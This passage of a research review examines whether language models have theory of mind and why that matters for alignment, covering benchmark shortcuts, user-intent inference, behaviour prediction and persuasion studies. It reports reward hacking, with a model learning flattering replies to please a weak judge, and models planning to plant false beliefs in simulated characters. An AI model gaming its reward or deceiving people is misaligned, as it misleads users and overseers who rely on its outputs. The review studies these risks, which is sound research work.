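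*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) provides stronger evidence of a shortcut. Sarangi and Salam trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven combinations of three benchmarks. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised its score on them from 27% to 91.5%. But on questions that required listing the characters who knew something, no trained version scored above 46%, compared with 43% before this training. On OpenToM, which was left out of training, scores stayed between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% before.

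The version trained on Hi-ToM also did better on harder questions. It answered 73% of first-order questions correctly and 94% of fourth-order ones, while the untrained model fell from 66% to 34%. A system that worked through nested beliefs one layer at a time should make more errors with four layers than with one. The trained model had probably learned a regularity in how the generator builds its hardest stories.

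Training seems to carry over to tests built in a similar way but not much further, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about transfer. Lu and colleagues also saw gains on ToMi, which they had not used for training. But ToMi and Hi-ToM both use templates about people moving objects between containers, while OpenToM's stories are longer and more natural.

Neither study trained a model on BigToM, and neither shows that any company has trained a commercial model on such tests. But if training on a few thousand questions can make a tiny model outscore GPT-4o, scores near 98% on a benchmark that has been public since 2023 are weak evidence of a general ability. Results on new kinds of test, like the word game, are harder to attribute to such training.

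### What kind of process produces the answers?

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to researchers using two different standards for theory of mind. Under behaviour matching, a model has theory of mind if it gives the answers people give. Computation matching also requires the model to reach those answers by the kind of process people use. Most positive findings rely on behaviour matching, while most negative findings, including Ullman's, rely on computation matching.

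They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching the forehead counts as a sign of self-recognition. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes, and the engineer concludes that either the robot recognises itself or the test was never valid for children. Neither conclusion follows, because the robot and the child can pass for different reasons. Ullman had answered Kosinski's dilemma in much the same way.

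Computation matching is hard to establish because psychologists disagree about how people infer others' mental states. People may use a rough theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer a belief from an action. They may instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. A model could match one of these accounts but not the others.

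Hu and colleagues favour the stricter standard and cite BigToM as an example of how to test for it. BigToM covers several linked inferences, so a model with a working account of minds should do well on all of them and answer consistently. This describes the design fairly, but BigToM still scores only answers. Inconsistent answers are evidence against a human-like process, but a model could also answer consistently because it had learned the template.

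Researchers have therefore begun to study the models' internal activity. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, who gave language models stories written for experiments that recorded single neurons in people. They found that the models' internal activity carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false, which doesn't establish that the models use this information to answer.

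Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. To find the units in a model that respond selectively to theory of mind, they compared each unit's activity on stories that require it with its activity on similar stories that don't. They then asked whether models use the same units for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. They report "suggestive evidence" that the two abilities share mechanisms.

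Their tests of behaviour also suggest that models use shared machinery for theory of mind and pragmatics. Across 48 open models, accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68. Better models tend to be better at everything, so the researchers also checked general language skill, which predicted pragmatic scores less well than theory-of-mind scores did. Shared machinery would be evidence against the idea that models learn a separate trick for each test, like the robot's rule about red dots. It would not establish that the machinery works as it does in people, since a crude habit, such as assuming that characters are always mistaken, could also work on several tasks.

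## Why does it matter for alignment whether models can read minds?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, whether those of a user, a developer or society. This is difficult partly because people rarely say exactly what they want. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024), Google researcher Winnie Street gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how filing works, and an assistant that guesses wrong will do the wrong task.

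To guess right, the assistant has to reason back from what the user has said and done, the kind of inference that GPT-4 found hardest on BigToM in 2023. The assistant's problem is harder than BigToM's. Those stories state what the character wants and ask only what she believes, whereas an assistant may know neither. If Mei the pearl diver collects the oyster, she may believe it holds a pearl, or she may know it is empty and want the shell. By Bayes' rule:

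P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

Several pairs of belief and desire can explain the same action equally well, so the assistant must either observe more behaviour or ask.

### Learning what a group wants

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) tried the first option in a simulation. Gandhi is the fourth of the paper's nine authors. The paper contrasts its method with Constitutional AI, in which people write down principles and developers train a model to follow them. Social Contract AI's only fixed principle is to find out what the group prefers and act accordingly.

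The test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Copies of GPT-4 played the users, each following a fixed policy such as "be selfish when making offers". The assistant, also GPT-4, started with a random policy. After each round of games, a separate copy read the record and wrote the assistant a new policy to match what the users had done. Fresh copies of the assistant then played the next round, given only that policy. The researchers ran 20 five-round simulations per setting.

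Selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything. The assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. In groups where 80% of users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the simulations produced a selfish assistant and the rest an altruistic one. The assistants reflected the mix of users across many simulations, but in any one simulation the assistant served only one type of user.

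The learned policies did not carry over well. After learning from selfish users who were dividing dollars, the assistant had to divide grams of medicine, and its offers shifted towards an altruistic default that the researchers had given it. A person who is stingy with money might well share medicine, so the selfish rule was not necessarily right, but the assistant had seen no evidence for generosity either. It also learned more slowly when users' manners were misleading. When altruistic users made their offers rudely, the assistant's offers still fell short of theirs after five rounds.

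The simulated users were also unusually easy to read. They never varied their offers, and the assistant only had to recover a short instruction that another copy of the same model was following. A real person who offers half the money may value fairness, or may be selfish and expect the other player to reject anything less. When the users were selfish, the method succeeded by producing a selfish assistant, and even perfect inference would not settle whether an assistant should go along with the values it infers.

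### Predicting what people say and do

Gandhi's more recent work replaces simulated users with human data. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to predict the next turn in everyday conversations between two people. They argue that accurate prediction requires a model to reason, at least implicitly, about the speaker's intent, beliefs and social context. The 11,118 training conversations are scripts that people wrote to resemble daily talk.

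The researchers compared two rewards. One was a second language model's judgment of how closely a predicted reply matched the meaning and information of the real one. The other was the log-probability the model being trained assigned to the real reply. They tried each reward with and without letting that model write out its thoughts first.

Combining thoughts with the second reward takes some mathematics, because the probability of a reply y to a conversation x depends on every train of thought z that the model might have had. The researchers therefore maximised a lower bound:

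log p(y | x) = log E[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)]

Here E is the average over thoughts that the model generates from x. In practice, the model writes 16 trains of thought, and training reinforces those that make the real reply more probable.

| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no thoughts | −4.4 | no wins |
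| Judge, with thoughts | −10.2 | no wins |
| Log-probability, no thoughts | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log-probability closer to zero is better. The win rate comes from two annotators, who chose between the model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations without knowing which was which. A rate of 50% would mean no overall preference.

Training with the judge raised the judge's scores but made the predictions worse. The models learned to write long, over-accommodating replies full of needless affirmations. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without doing the intended task. The judge was a copy of the small Qwen model. The same tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. An assistant trained to impress a weak judge could therefore sound more attentive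 while getting worse at anticipating people.

The gap between the two best win rates is too small to mean much with 100 conversations. The log-probabilities are better evidence that thinking helps, though they come from one small model and one narrow set of dialogues.

Two months later, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), with Gandhi as joint second author, turned from words to actions in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They used 1.9 million screenshots taken from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in 2021. A vision-language model converted these into about 360,000 short descriptions of what each person did. Their system, LongNAP, reads 16 recent actions and predicts the next eight. Before predicting, it writes down what the person seems to be doing, uses that text to search its notes on their past behaviour, and revises its reasoning. In training,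 its reward depends on how closely the prediction matches what the person did next.

LongNAP averaged 0.38 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 when each person had a separate model. The best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples of the person's past actions, averaged 0.27. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which the researchers treat as mostly correct, and that share rose to 26% when the model was most confident. Its relative lead over Gemini shrank from 39% to 13% on people whose data it had not trained on.

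An AI judge supplied the reward here too and also graded the results, so the scores alone cannot rule out reward hacking. But two of the authors also compared predictions themselves, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons. A stronger judge may have helped, and it may be harder to bluff about which app someone opens next than about what they might say.

A model can predict what people do and still be wrong about what they want. In one of the paper's examples, a person snoozes an alarm three times and the model predicts a fourth, but the person may well want to get up. Street describes a similar risk in conversations with users. A system that predicts their reactions may please them now in ways that undermine their longer-term goals, for example by confirming the biases of a voter who wants to pick the best candidate.

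### Do better test scores help users?

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four methods that raise scores on theory of mind benchmarks also improve conversations with users. Two of the methods change only the prompt. One tells the model to foresee how a situation may develop and reflect on it, and the other tells it to take the other person's perspective. The other two methods train the model further, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B, and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

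In the first set of tests, simulated users worked with the models on school and college questions, code and documents. No method produced a statistically significant gain. On the questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.4% at best, and every modified version of Llama did slightly worse than the original.

Results were better in simulated mental-health counselling, where each of the two prompting methods raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58. But both kinds of further training significantly lowered Llama's ratings for ethics. In a second set of support conversations, for instance, reinforcement learning lowered its ethics rating from 5.92 to 5.52.

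Finally, 100 people each held a three-round conversation about a problem such as a job crisis and ranked anonymous replies from different versions of the same model. They showed no significant preference for any version. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama.

These results count against the four methods more than against theory of mind itself. Answering a physics question requires little reading of the user's mind, and the gains in counselling may have been too small to notice. The drop in ethics may also be a side effect of retraining a small model, since neither prompting method caused a significant drop. Still, the claim that a higher benchmark score helps users needs evidence from users, and this study found none. In the BigToM paper, Gandhi and colleagues had called for tests in which people or simulated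 agents interact with a model.

### One ability, two uses

The BigToM paper, which Gandhi wrote with three co-authors, also contains the clearest statement on benefits and risks that carries his name. The paper suggests in its introduction that models with such abilities could be better at teaching, learning from and collaborating with people. In its conclusion, it calls the ability a foundation for "exciting use cases and problematic misuse", but doesn't name a particular misuse. Gandhi's website does not discuss risk.

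Kosinski names deceit and manipulation as specific risks. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, adds invasion of privacy and collective misalignment among interacting systems.

Street makes the fullest argument that the same ability produces both the benefits and the dangers. An assistant that can tell what a user does not know can explain something at the right level, but it can also leave out the fact that would have changed the user's mind. Street cites research in which the ringleaders among school bullies had better theory of mind than their followers or victims. In a simulated negotiation game, agents that could reason through more layers of belief, up to five, outscored those that could reason through fewer. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which Street co-wrote, warns that such agents could give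 their users a powerful advantage over everyone else.

Weak theory of mind has its own dangers, so keeping models bad at reading people would not make them safe. In one of Street's examples, an assistant mistakes a user's frustration with a boss for a wish to quit and sends a resignation letter.

Street's argument is convincing about inferring what someone believes, but to manipulate that person, a system must also plan how to change the belief and be disposed to carry out the plan. BigToM tests only inference, so a model could do well on it and still be unable to plan a deception, or be able to plan one but never attempt it.

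### Can models plan to change someone's mind?

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called MindGames to test planning. Jared Moore, the first author, had also worked on Social Contract AI. In the game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each with effects on three things the target may like or dislike, such as the speed of AI development. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target does not know four of them and starts out preferring C. Revealing two particular facts will lead the target to choose A, but revealing all four would lead it to choose B. The persuader cannot lie, so it must choose which facts to reveal.

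The target is a scripted bot that always picks the best option based on the facts it has. It answers questions about what it knows and values but volunteers nothing. Depending on the condition, the persuader either sees this information from the start or has to ask for it. When the information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When it was hidden, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do reliably better than the 10% the researchers allowed for chance.

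A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the newer o3 and added human targets. Some targets played a role with assigned values, and others acted on their own views.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 wins | People win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Scripted bot | Visible | 65% | 22% |
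| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own views | Visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot with hidden values, o3 revealed about twice as many facts as people did and asked fewer questions. That approach failed with the bot, but o3 won about half its games with human role-players whose values were hidden, while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states. They suggest that o3 relies on learned associations, whereas people use a causal model of the mind, but they accept that poor multi-step planning or an awkward conversation partner could also explain its failure with the bot.

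The results with human targets warrant some caution. When the target's values were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant. The last two rows include only 41 games by o3, after the researchers excluded more than half of all trials in that experiment. Winning also doesn't necessarily mean manipulation. Role-players almost never chose an option that was worse for them than the bot's choice would have been, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. Some of o3's wins therefore came from options that suited both sides.

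The jump from 6% to 65% against the bot may matter more for safety than o3's failure to ask questions. It suggests that a model can plan quite well when given a profile of its target. A system like LongNAP, which keeps notes on a person's habits, could supply one. The evidence that profiles help against people is weaker. The gain with role-players was not significant, and the gain with people acting on their own views depended on which trials the researchers excluded.

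### Planting beliefs through action

A model can also change what someone believes without arguing. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to create specific beliefs in simulated characters, who believed what they saw and went where the model sent them. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a file is in the office, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move the file. Some goals involved beliefs about others' beliefs. Six models each attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people split the same 600 between them.

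GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a finished story and had to say what was true and who believed what. The two versions allow a direct comparison of inferring beliefs with planning to create them. The counts for tasks that involved at least one false belief give these success rates:

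| Model | Answering every question correctly | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The four models were about equally good at recognizing false beliefs, but GPT-5 was far better at creating them in others. It completed 74 tasks despite having failed the questions about them. A benchmark like BigToM could give these models similar scores and miss the difference that matters most for manipulation.

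Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign for alignment. This offers little reassurance, because the gap reflects difficulty rather than reluctance. To create a false belief, a model has to control what a character does not see as well as what the character sees, and people found this harder too. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5. Real people would be harder to steer than characters who go wherever they are sent.

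None of these experiments measures whether a model is disposed to deceive, because the researchers gave the models their goals. Slater and colleagues say their results offer no evidence about when a model would choose to make someone believe something false. Misuse does not depend on that choice, since a scammer can supply the goal and the model only has to comply. But Street also raises the possibility that a model could deceive because of its own tendencies. To test for that, researchers would have to give a model a goal it could reach either honestly or by deceiving someone, and let it choose.
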